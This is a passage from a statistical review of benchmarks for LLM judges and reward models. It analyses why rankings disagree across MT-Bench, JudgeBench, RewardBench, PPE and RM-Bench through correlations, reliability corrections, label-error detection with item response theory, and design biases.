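In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran 21 general-purpose models as judges on MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons), JudgeBench (350) and RewardBench (2,981). The models ranged from Mixtral 8x22B, released in April 2024, to GPT-5.4 and other models from early 2026. Every judge used the same pairwise prompt at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. The researchers switched off or limited built-in reasoning where they could, so the results may not hold for judges that reason at length. On RewardBench, they randomised which response came first. The usual loading script always puts the chosen response first, which would give a perfect score to a judge that always picked the first answer.

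They scored the judges by Cohen's kappa, which separates them to very different degrees on the three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.376 | 0.511 | 0.135 |
| RewardBench | 0.616 | 0.898 | 0.282 |
| JudgeBench | 0.271 | 0.875 | 0.604 |

Three generations of OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, have kappas of 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench; 0.745, 0.809 and 0.879 on RewardBench; and 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench. Someone who saw only the MT-Bench results would conclude that OpenAI's models had hardly improved as judges in two years.

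Eleven of the 21 judges differ by four or more places between their best and worst rank. These seven moved the furthest:

| Judge | Rank on MT-Bench | Rank on JudgeBench | Rank on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 7 | 6 |

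Llama 3.3 70B shifts the most, falling 15 places. The paper's abstract gives the maximum as 14, and one of its figures ranks Llama 19th on JudgeBench instead of 20th. Both numbers match the full table if Claude Sonnet 4 is left out, so they probably date from before the study included that judge.

Each of the seven judges ranks either higher on both JudgeBench and RewardBench than on MT-Bench, or lower on both. The correlations for the whole group show the same pattern.

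| | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| JudgeBench | | 0.89 |

Pearson's correlation gives 0.84 for JudgeBench with RewardBench. For MT-Bench it gives 0.66 with JudgeBench and 0.64 with RewardBench.

Even the moderate agreement with MT-Bench comes from the judges at the top and bottom of the ranking. Without the top four and bottom four judges on MT-Bench, 13 remain, with kappas between 0.430 and 0.465. Among these 13, MT-Bench correlates at −0.26 with JudgeBench and −0.18 with RewardBench, while JudgeBench and RewardBench still correlate at 0.80. Some drop was inevitable because the 13 have similar MT-Bench scores, which leaves little variation to correlate with the other benchmarks. But they are more than half the group and include most of the judges a developer would find hard to choose between. For those judges, MT-Bench scores don't usefully predict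 rankings on the other two benchmarks.

Norman and colleagues offer two reasons for the shifts. Scores on MT-Bench are so close that tiny differences move a judge several places, and the benchmarks measure somewhat different things, with MT-Bench closer to preference and JudgeBench closer to correctness. Their data can't show how much each reason contributes, because the JudgeBench and RewardBench rankings would still agree with each other and disagree with MT-Bench's even if MT-Bench's were largely random.

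The correlations also depend on the scoring rule. Ranking the judges by plain percentage agreement, which leaves out ties on MT-Bench, raises that benchmark's correlation with JudgeBench from 0.50 to 0.63 and with RewardBench from 0.51 to 0.73. The correlation between JudgeBench and RewardBench hardly changes, at 0.88. Claude Sonnet 4 rises from 13th to 6th on MT-Bench. Some of the apparent disagreement about judge quality is therefore probably disagreement about when to call a tie.

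### Reward models from one laboratory

Malik and colleagues, who built RewardBench 2, also trained many reward models. They published scores for 17 of them on RewardBench 2, the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and both halves of PPE. They had picked these 17 for a training experiment in which the reward models had to use the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units) as the policy.

The restriction makes the 17 models unusually similar. All have about 8 billion parameters and descend from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, either through Meta's Instruct version or through Tulu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They differ in preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. Any agreement between the benchmarks therefore cannot come from differences in model size, as it could among the 21 judges.

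The researchers deliberately made three of the 17 models bad by training them on flipped preference data, in which the rejected response counts as the chosen one. The worst of these scores 6.1% on RewardBench 2 and 21.9% on RewardBench, both far below chance. The correlations among the other 14 models are as follows.

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE correctness | PPE human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
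| RewardBench 2 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| RewardBench | | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| RM-Bench | | | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| PPE correctness | | | | 0.49 |

The human-preference half of PPE correlates least with the other four benchmarks. Each correlation has a wide margin of error because it is based on only fourteen models, but all four correlations with human preference are 0.49 or lower, while all six among the other benchmarks are 0.66 or higher.

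The narrow range of the human-preference scores may not explain their lower correlations with the other benchmarks. The scores run from 59.5% to 63.5%, compared with 49.8% to 72.6% for the same models on RewardBench 2. But RM-Bench has almost as narrow a range, from 65.9% to 71.2%, and still correlates at 0.78 with RewardBench 2. A lack of items is also an unlikely explanation, because the human-preference half of PPE has far more items than any of the other benchmarks.

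Differences between groups of models cannot explain why RewardBench 2 correlates more strongly with PPE correctness than with PPE human preference. The three models built on Llama Instruct score high nearly everywhere, which would raise every correlation in the table, but the gap is wider within a more uniform group of nine of the 14 models than in the full set. These nine all started from a Tulu model and trained on data that included the Tulu preference mix. Among them, RewardBench 2 correlates at 0.89 with PPE correctness and at 0.19 with PPE human preference.

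### How the choice of models changes the correlation

The three bad models greatly affect the results. The next table compares RewardBench 2 with the two halves of PPE for three selections of models. The last selection also leaves out a Tulu model trained at a high learning rate for three passes, which ranks last of the 14 ordinary models on RewardBench 2 and on both halves of PPE.

| Models | Human preference: Pearson | Human preference: Spearman | Correctness: Pearson | Correctness: Spearman |
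|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 14, without the three bad ones | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 13, without the weakest of the 14 as well | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Across all 17 models, RewardBench 2 correlates strongly with human preference (Pearson's r = 0.89) and correctness (0.95), which suggests that it measures much the same thing as each. Across only 13 of them, the correlation with human preference almost disappears, while the correlation with correctness is still 0.75.

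Pearson's correlation depends on the covariance, which is found by multiplying each model's distances from the two averages and summing the products over all the models. The worst model is 50.5 points below average on RewardBench 2 and 23.8 points below on human preference, so it alone adds about 1,200 to a total of about 1,750. The three bad models account for 85% of the total. The correlation of 0.89 therefore comes mostly from both benchmarks giving low scores to reward models with reversed preferences.

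Rank correlation is less sensitive to very low scores, because a model can't rank lower than last, but it still falls from 0.56 to 0.23. One of the three bad models gets 62.2% on human preference, more than six of the 14 ordinary models, although its 41.4% on RewardBench 2 is lower than any of theirs.

These figures are all correct, but they are useful for different purposes. The sample should include broken reward models if the goal is to test whether a benchmark can detect them. A developer choosing among reward models that all basically work needs the correlation for those models alone, which is much lower. A statement such as "RewardBench 2 correlates at 0.89 with human preference" therefore means little without a description of the models used to calculate it.

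The correlation also depends on who trained the models. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench correlate less for outside models than for the ones they had trained themselves. They took this as a possible sign of "metric capture" by the first version, which had been the standard test for over a year. Developers may have chosen data and settings that raised their scores on it without making their reward models better in general. This was less likely for the researchers' own models, which they had tuned for later use or trained for open-ended exploration.

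### Reward models from many developers

A larger table in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how outside models score. It compares eight new reward models from the company Skywork AI with earlier ones on seven benchmarks, the five that Malik and colleagues used plus JudgeBench and RMB. Twenty-four of the earlier models are ordinary reward models with a score on every benchmark. They range from under 2 billion to 70 billion parameters and are built on several different base models.

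| | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE correctness | JudgeBench | PPE human preference | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| RewardBench 2 | | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| RM-Bench | | | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| PPE correctness | | | | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| JudgeBench | | | | | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| PPE human preference | | | | | | 0.68 |

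Agreement is much weaker for the outside models than for Malik and colleagues' own. The correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPE correctness falls from 0.83 to 0.34, and that between RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench from 0.78 to 0.29. The two versions of RewardBench are the exception. Their correlation falls only from 0.93 to 0.90, so the ranking of the outside models in this sample gives little sign that the two versions have diverged.

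Metric capture could still be occurring in a different form. If developers tuned their models to the first version and the second tests similar skills, scores on both would rise together and correlate less with scores on other benchmarks. Liu, Zeng and colleagues give some support for this. They found that as RewardBench scores rise from about 80% to over 90%, the average score on newer benchmarks may rise, fall or stay the same. Among the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 share the same base model or very similar training data.

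One model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, noticeably affects this table as well. It ties for first place on RewardBench 2 but comes last on JudgeBench, RMB and PPE human preference. Its 52.3% on human preference is barely better than chance, which is odd for a reward model that scores 94.4% on RewardBench. One possible explanation is an error in how it was run. Excluding it raises RewardBench 2's correlation with PPE correctness from 0.34 to 0.49 and with PPE human preference from 0.15 to 0.30, so the difference between the two correlations stays at 0.19.

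The matrix leaves out Skywork's eight new models for two reasons. The first is that they widen the range of scores. All eight score higher than all 24 earlier models on both halves of PPE, so adding them raises the correlation between the two halves from 0.46 to 0.77, even though the order of the earlier models stays the same.

The second reason is that it is unclear what the high scores of one model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, mean. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched seven benchmarks for items with wrong labels, including RM-Bench, JudgeBench and both versions of RewardBench. They flagged an item when stronger models disagreed with its label more often than weaker ones did. A good reward model should usually disagree with the wrong labels. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 78% of them, while the other reward models they tested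 agreed 38% of the time.

Land and Bikel suggest that benchmark items may have accidentally entered the model's training data, or that its developers optimised too closely for these benchmarks. They say that one cannot tell which from the responses alone. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tried to prevent contamination by removing training examples that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. Such a filter would miss paraphrases, and it would not prevent overfitting through repeated testing.

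*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models on responses to rewritten prompts. For every two models, it selected the ten pairs of responses on which they disagreed most, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response in each pair was better. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the published RewardBench 2 ranking, came last, agreeing with Claude on 24.9% of the pairs. Two related Skywork models came seventh and ninth. This doesn't prove that the Skywork models are poor, because pairs chosen for extreme disagreement are not typical of those a reward model scores in use, and Claude was the only judge. It does show that first place on RewardBench 2 doesn't necessarily carry over when the test items are chosen differently.

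Liu, Zeng and colleagues also tested two judge models on all seven benchmarks, and the judges' ranks depend heavily on the benchmark. Added to the 24 earlier reward models, GPT-4o would rank first on RMB and on both halves of PPE, but 18th on RewardBench. GPT-4 set the labels for RMB, which may favour a model from the same company, but that can't explain the result on PPE, where the labels come from people and automatic checks. If judges and reward models were pooled, the correlations between benchmarks would therefore partly reflect the difference between the two kinds of model.

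*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) has the newest table of this sort, with 21 models on five benchmarks. It adds little because it reuses the scores of earlier models from Liu, Zeng and colleagues where possible, but the entries that differ are informative. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, has 59.7% on JudgeBench in the older table and 53.2% in the newer one. That 6.5-point gap is enough to move it from 20th place to last, because the 24 earlier models span only 12.7 points on JudgeBench.

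### Correctness labels and preference labels

The three tables cover different models, and their correlations differ widely, but they share a pattern when the benchmarks are grouped by label type. JudgeBench, PPE correctness, RM-Bench and the two versions of RewardBench mostly have correctness-style labels, while MT-Bench, PPE human preference and RMB have preference labels.

| Models | Average correlation between two correctness-style benchmarks | Average correlation between a correctness-style and a preference benchmark |
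|---|---|---|
| 21 judges, Norman and colleagues | 0.89 (one pair) | 0.50 (two pairs) |
| 14 reward models, Malik and colleagues | 0.77 (six pairs) | 0.43 (four pairs) |
| 24 reward models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues | 0.48 (ten pairs) | 0.20 (ten pairs) |

In each table, the correctness-style benchmarks agree with one another more than they agree with the preference benchmarks, by 0.28 to 0.39. Only the third table has two preference benchmarks, and they correlate at 0.68, higher than any other pair except the two RewardBenches, even though one uses preferences from visitors to a website and the other uses preferences from GPT-4.

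Among the 24 outside models, the benchmarks don't divide clearly by type of label. PPE human preference correlates at 0.46 with both JudgeBench and PPE correctness, higher than RewardBench 2 does with either. Label type can't explain this, or why agreement between RewardBench 2 and PPE correctness falls from 0.83 in one set of models to 0.34 in another. The benchmarks with preference labels also differ from the rest in their prompts, the models that wrote the responses, and their treatment of ties, so something other than the labels may separate the two groups.

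## Disagreement caused by noise

If researchers replaced a benchmark's items with new ones of the same kind, every judge's score would change a little. This random error lowers the correlation between two benchmarks even when both measure the same ability, because good luck on one set of items doesn't carry over to the other. The underlying correlation between MT-Bench and JudgeBench could therefore be higher than the observed 0.50.

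### How random error lowers a correlation

Classical test theory, the traditional statistical theory of test scores, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. The true score is the average that a test-taker would get over endless repetitions of the test. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

$$\rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

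Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true scores and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) describes reliability as the share of the differences that would reappear if the measurement were repeated.

In 1904 Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is also named, worked out how much random error shrinks a correlation and how to undo it. His correction for attenuation divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

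$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{obs}}}{\sqrt{\rho_X \, \rho_Y}}$$

If two benchmarks measure the same ability and each has a reliability of 0.80, their scores should correlate at about 0.80 instead of 1. An observed correlation of 0.40 between two benchmarks with this reliability would mean a true correlation of 0.50.

Longer tests are more reliable because errors on separate items partly cancel. Making a test $K$ times as long changes its reliability from $\rho$ to $K\rho / (1 + (K-1)\rho)$, so doubling a test's length raises a reliability of 0.80 to 0.89.

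### How noisy MT-Bench and JudgeBench are

Norman and colleagues report one kappa per judge and benchmark. They give no confidence intervals because, they argue, each kappa is calculated on the full benchmark and is not a sample estimate. That is reasonable for describing how a judge did on those 2,391 comparisons, but estimating how it would do on similar ones requires treating the comparisons as a sample.

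Their tables contain enough to estimate the reliabilities. If a judge agrees with the label on a share $p_o$ of $n$ items, and agreement by chance is $p_e$, the standard error of its kappa is roughly

$$SE(\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{1-p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n}}$$

The square of this number estimates the error variance. Dividing it by the variance of the 21 kappas gives the share of that variance due to noise, and the remaining share is the reliability.

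| | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 2,391 | 350 | 2,981 |
| Mean kappa of the 21 judges | 0.444 | 0.554 | 0.810 |
| Chance agreement (assumed) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Standard error of a typical kappa | 0.0148 | 0.0445 | 0.0107 |
| Standard deviation of the 21 kappas | 0.0335 | 0.1889 | 0.0831 |
| Estimated reliability | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

JudgeBench has about a seventh as many items as MT-Bench but is more reliable, because its scores are spread almost six times as widely. If MT-Bench also had only 350 items, its reliability would be about 0.38.

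Correcting for noise raises the correlation between MT-Bench and JudgeBench from 0.50 to 0.50 / √(0.80 × 0.94) = 0.58, where 0.80 and 0.94 are their respective reliabilities. The same correction raises the correlation between JudgeBench and RewardBench from 0.89 to 0.93. The gap between the two correlations narrows only from 0.39 to 0.35, so noise appears to explain a small part of it. For noise to explain the whole gap, MT-Bench's reliability would have to be about 0.31, which would require three and a half times the estimated error variance.

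This estimate relies on assumptions that are partly wrong, some making it too high and others too low. The formula treats the judges' errors as independent, but all 21 judges saw the same items. If a benchmark contains many hard items by chance, every judge scores lower and the ranking stays the same. Only error that differs between judges changes the ranking. If the errors of any two judges correlated at 0.5, the relevant noise would be half as large, the reliabilities would be 0.90 and 0.97, and the corrected correlation would be only 0.54.

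On the other hand, MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons cover only 80 questions, about 30 comparisons each, and a judge that misunderstands a question may get many of that question's comparisons wrong. Survey statisticians allow for such clusters by multiplying the error variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho_w$, where $m$ is the size of a cluster and $\rho_w$ the correlation within it. A within-question correlation of 0.05 would multiply the error variance by 2.45, lower MT-Bench's reliability to 0.52 and raise the corrected correlation to 0.72. With a within-question correlation of about 0.09, noise could account for the whole gap if the judges' shared errors did nothing to offset it. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, which would let researchers resample whole questions and settle how much of the gap noise explains. Until then, the best estimate is that noise explains a small part of the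 gap, but that estimate is not secure.

The correction is also exact only for Pearson's correlation. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that it is an approximation for rank correlations. The uncertainty grows when reliabilities are low. The correction raises Pearson's correlation between MT-Bench and JudgeBench from 0.66 to about 0.76.

### When the correction fails

For the 13 judges in the middle of the MT-Bench ranking, the estimated reliability is negative, which is impossible for a share of variance. This happens because their kappas have a standard deviation of 0.0111, which is smaller than the standard error of a single kappa. The judges were close together to begin with, and the standard error doesn't account for the shared items. Chance may still have produced much of their order on MT-Bench, so the correlation of −0.26 with JudgeBench among these 13 is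 poor evidence that the two benchmarks reward opposite qualities.

Li and Ni had the same problem with two measures of how hard each training image is for an image classifier. They correlated the measures within each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset, and estimated the reliabilities from two training runs. Spearman's formula gave correlations above 1 in magnitude in 70 of the 100 classes. The largest was about 24,000, because dividing by a reliability close to zero can produce an arbitrarily large number.

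They propose correcting a correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper confidence limits of the reliabilities, which keeps the correction modest. In simulations with a true correlation of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.2, this rule more than halved the mean squared error when there were 500 units. With 20 units, about the number of judges in Norman and colleagues' study, it left the correlation uncorrected in 94% of runs. A small group of similar models doesn't provide enough information for the correction.

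### How uncertain a correlation from 14 or 21 models is

More items make each score more precise, but they don't add models. A correlation from 21 judges would change if researchers had picked 21 others, even if every benchmark had endless items. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is to transform the correlation:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad SE(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

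For a correlation of 0.50 from 21 judges, $z$ is 0.549 and its standard error is 0.236. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.087 and 1.011, which transform back to a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.77. The correct interval for a rank correlation is slightly wider.

| Benchmarks | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench and JudgeBench | 21 judges | 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
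| JudgeBench and RewardBench | 21 judges | 0.89 | 0.74 to 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 and PPE correctness | 14 reward models from one laboratory | 0.83 | 0.54 to 0.94 |
| RewardBench 2 and PPE human preference | the same 14 | 0.38 | −0.19 to 0.76 |
| RewardBench 2 and PPE correctness | 24 reward models from many developers | 0.34 | −0.07 to 0.65 |

Two correlations can differ even when their intervals overlap, particularly when both come from the same models. Williams's t-test compares two correlations that share a variable. JudgeBench's rank correlation is 0.50 with MT-Bench and 0.89 with RewardBench. If it agreed equally well with both, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000. With Pearson's correlations, which are 0.66 and 0.84, it would arise about one time in nine. The evidence that JudgeBench agrees more closely with RewardBench is therefore strong for the order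 of the judges but weak for the distances between them. Among the 14 reward models, a difference as large as that between 0.83 and 0.38 would arise by chance about 3 times in 100.

Agreement between RewardBench 2 and PPE correctness drops from 0.83 in one group of reward models to 0.34 in the other. Sampling error alone would produce a drop this large only about 1 time in 40, so it is unlikely to be the explanation.

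All these figures assume that the models are independent, but seven of the 21 judges come from OpenAI, four from Anthropic and three from Google. If the judges from each developer were copies of one another, there would be ten independent judges, and the interval for the correlation of 0.50 would run from −0.19 to 0.86. They are not copies, since GPT-5.4 has nearly twice GPT-4o's kappa on JudgeBench, so the correct interval is narrower than this one but wider than the one that assumes independence.

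Desai and colleagues handle this by resampling whole families. They draw model families at random, with replacement, include every model from each family drawn, and recompute the correlation. They repeat this many times, and the interval is the range that covers the middle 95% of the correlations. Their 53 models belong to 31 families, which is enough for the method to work. It would not work for the 14 reward models from one laboratory, because they all descend from Llama 3.1 8B. The intervals for those 14 models describe what might happen with other models of that kind, not reward models in general.

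### Finding wrong labels

Random error also comes from the labels. A reward model that picks the better response loses a point if the benchmark mislabels the other one as right. Land and Bikel searched for mislabelled items using the answers of 114 models, six of them reward models, to 20,986 items. The items come from seven benchmarks, of which three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics and four test judgements of responses.

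Their method is a form of item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the properties of the items together. The probability that model $m$ agrees with the label of item $i$ is

$$P(y_{im}=1) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

The model's ability is $\theta_m$. Each item has four parameters. Its difficulty $b_i$ is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends, and its discrimination $a_i$ is how steep the curve is there. The floor $c_i$ is the probability that a very weak model agrees with the label, which is about 0.5 on a pair if weak models guess. The ceiling $d_i$ is the same probability for an arbitrarily strong model, and it should be near 1 if the label is correct. If the label is wrong, agreement falls as ability rises, and the ceiling is near 0.

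For a pair with $a = 2$, $b = 0$, $c = 0.5$ and a ceiling of 1, a weak model with an ability of −1 agrees with the label 56% of the time, and a strong model with an ability of 1 agrees 94% of the time. If the ceiling is 0 instead, the weak model agrees 44% of the time and the strong model 6%.

Land and Bikel proceeded in four steps:

1. They dropped 1,822 items that could not help, mostly because every generative model gave the same answer. This left 19,164.
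2. They estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which the more accurate models tended to agree with the label more often. For this step they fixed every ceiling at 1.
3. They held the abilities fixed and fitted each of the 19,164 items twice, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0.
4. They subtracted the average log-likelihood of the first fit from that of the second. A positive difference means that the falling curve explains the answers better, and they flagged the item.

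Suppose the strong model rejects the label on the pair above and the weak model accepts it. With a ceiling of 1, these outcomes have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.56, and their logarithms average −1.70. With a ceiling of 0, the probabilities are 0.94 and 0.44, and the average is −0.44. The difference is +1.26, so the item looks mislabelled. Differences for real items are much smaller, because 114 models never split so cleanly into strong ones that reject the label and weak ones that accept it, and each fit can adjust the other three parameters.

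Land and Bikel tried a simpler approach, letting the software set each ceiling and flagging the low ones, but it worked less well. Most ceilings ended up almost exactly at 1, so they could not be used to rank the items, and the software sometimes reached a poor solution. One wrongly labelled item from RewardBench 2 got a ceiling of 0.73 and would have been missed.

### How good the detector is

The 20,000 items were too many to recheck by hand, so Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 as the reference. It read arguments from models on both sides and classified each label as right, wrong or a matter of taste. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% of those that weren't matters of taste had wrong labels. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% had labels that were wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

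GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing it from the panel barely changed the ranking of suspicious items, but it may still make the same mistakes as the other strong models. The researchers reviewed the most strongly flagged items themselves, except those from GPQA Diamond, a science test written by experts. They assumed that its labels were correct, but the detector flagged six of its items. On these, weaker models seemed to answer at random, while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong answer. The method fails on items where stronger models are not more likely to be right.

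The method also needs a fairly large panel of models. Its precision among the 100 most suspicious items was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

The 874 flagged items are unevenly distributed. RM-Bench accounts for 596 of them, but it contains several versions of each response, so one bad label can appear many times. The flagged share is 32% in RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons and less than 1% in RewardBench's reasoning section.

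Most of the errors came from mechanical rules for building a benchmark. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, for example, some of the concise answers labeled correct are too short to be useful. One prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The answer labeled correct only restates the task in a sentence, while the one labeled incorrect is a working program.

Other errors came from older datasets. JudgeBench has a question about how far a hawk's prey travels as it falls. The original problem's answer was 209.1 metres, but MMLU-Pro's answer key has 198.7, and JudgeBench inherited the mistake. Both responses in the pair are wrong. The remaining items have no single best answer. For example, the geometric mean of 8 and −10 is undefined in real numbers but exists in complex ones, and the benchmark accepts only the complex answer.

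### Why wrong labels can raise agreement

Random labeling errors mainly bring reward models' scores closer together. If a share $e$ of the labels is reversed, a model with true accuracy $A$ on pairs scores $A(1-2e) + e$. With 5% of labels wrong, true accuracies of 90% and 70% become scores of 86% and 68%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18. The same amount of sampling error then disturbs the ranking a little more, which slightly lowers agreement with other benchmarks.

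Wrong labels that two benchmarks share can raise the correlation between their scores. Suppose each benchmark has a reliability of 0.80 and the abilities they measure correlate at 0.50. With independent errors, their scores should correlate at 0.40. If half of the error variance comes from the same wrong labels and affects each model equally on both benchmarks, the correlation rises to 0.50. Spearman's formula assumes independent errors, so it would "correct" this figure to 0.63, even though the raw figure already matches the true correlation. Li and Ni measured a similar effect in simulation, where a correlation of 0.3 between the errors of two measures added 0.15 to the estimate.

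Reward model benchmarks can share such errors when they draw on the same datasets. RewardBench and RM-Bench both use HumanEvalPack for code, XSTest for safety and AlpacaEval for chat. HumanEvalPack's unit tests pass some faulty programs, which both benchmarks then label as correct. One such program in RewardBench always rounds down although the prompt asks for the nearest integer, and one in RM-Bench returns a single number instead of two. A reward model that penalizes these bugs loses points on both benchmarks. The effect on RewardBench is probably tiny, since only four items in its reasoning section were flagged.

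Wrong labels can also make two benchmarks disagree. Some of RewardBench's labels wrongly favour long answers because GPT-4 scored them higher. One such answer, a list of 13 rules of business etiquette in Japan, includes the false claim that women are expected to lead meetings. The wrong labels in RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons favour answers that are too short. These errors raise a reward model's score on RewardBench and lower it on RM-Bench if the model favours long answers.

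Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, while its peers agreed with 38%. If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, that difference would raise its accuracy score relative to its peers by 0.05 × 0.40, or 2 points. By comparison, the 14 reward models from one laboratory span only 5.3 points on RM-Bench. Skywork AI has not released the training data for this generation of models, so Land and Bikel could not check whether the data contained the flagged items.

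### Errors that repeat

Spearman's correction removes only errors that change from one repetition to the next, so an error that recurs every time is counted as part of the "true score". Norman and colleagues had 17 of their judges repeat their verdicts three to five times. Agreement between runs, measured by a coefficient that is 1 when all runs match, averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge on both, at 0.99 and 0.98, yet it has the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench. This is partly because its verdict often depends on which answer comes first, an error that recurs across runs.

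Taking the majority verdict over repeated runs of a judge reduces noise but not bias. Labelled examples can correct a bias, as *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) shows for panels of judges. If the judges err independently, the best weight for a judge with accuracy $p$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$. A judge that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85. One that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, which reverses its verdicts and makes it just as useful. Only a judge that is right exactly half the time gets a weight of zero.

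Real judges don't err independently, so Li also tested the idea on four benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, a calibrated panel of all 174 reward models had a log loss (a penalty for misplaced confidence) of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the best five. However, the method learns from labels, so it would also learn any errors in them.

Whether a difference counts as noise depends on what researchers consider a repetition of the same measurement. Li and Ni treat prompt wording as noise if it isn't specified in the reported result, but they keep settings separate if they are specified. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the language model Qwen2-1.5B scored 3.8 points below Llama-3.2-3B with no worked examples in the prompt and 16.6 points above it with two. This reversal is stable, so averaging the two settings would mistake it for random error.

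### What a reliability coefficient describes

Zhu extends the warning to reliability coefficients themselves. The best known for right-or-wrong items is KR-20:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of items (in Zhu's study, the ten points on each checklist), $p_j$ is the share of positive verdicts on item $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. The formula has no term for the judge, which explains why its value was about 0.52 for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and a perfect marker.

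The match was partly luck. Random errors at the judge's actual rate of 4.72% would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's mistakes tended to fall on the same answers, which raised KR-20 again by making its verdicts look more consistent. In simulations at the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. A judge with a 20% error rate could get the same KR-20 as one with a 10% error rate if the answers it marked varied more in quality.

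Two other coefficients were misleading in the same way. When a pass required between four and seven of the ten points, the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time. The dependability index, which readers can mistake for that accuracy, was 0.52 to 0.74 for the judge and only 0.54 to 0.68 for a perfect marker. Livingston-Lewis accuracy was 0.75 to 0.85 for a perfect marker, because it counts the choice of checklist points as a source of error.

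Zhu recommends calculating every reliability coefficient for the correct verdicts as well as the judge's, and reporting the judge's errors directly. The judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. No reliability coefficient had detected this leniency. The study covers one judge and 180 usable answers to 13 questions, so the figures are illustrative, but the argument about the formulas doesn't depend on them.

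The reliabilities of 0.80 for MT-Bench and 0.94 for JudgeBench also depend on the mix of 21 judges. The kappas of the seven judges ranked 7th to 13th on JudgeBench have a standard deviation of 0.035, which is smaller than the standard error of about 0.043 that sampling 350 items would produce if the judges' errors were independent. JudgeBench therefore gives a developer little help in choosing among those seven, despite its high reliability across the whole group.

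## Disagreement caused by the method of testing

A benchmark's design can cause errors that recur on every run. For example, a reward model that prefers long answers always has an advantage on a benchmark whose correct answers are long. Reward model benchmarks differ in seven design features.

| Feature | How it varies | Models it may favour |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the responses | GPT-4o wrote most of RM-Bench's; 20 models supplied RewardBench 2's | Reward models from the author's family |
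| Origin of the errors | JudgeBench uses a model's own mistakes; RM-Bench plants errors in chat answers | Models that notice signs of a planted error |
| Number of responses | Two, four or a longer list | Judges that cope with long prompts |
| Form of the verdict | A choice between responses, or a rating of each | Judges that give finely graded ratings |
| Length and style | RM-Bench varies both systematically; most others don't | Models whose taste in style matches the right answers |
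| Order of presentation | Fixed, random or both ways round | Judges with no leaning towards one position |
| Source of the labels | People, programs or a model such as GPT-4 | Models that resemble whoever set the labels |

### Fifty-six benchmarks for language models

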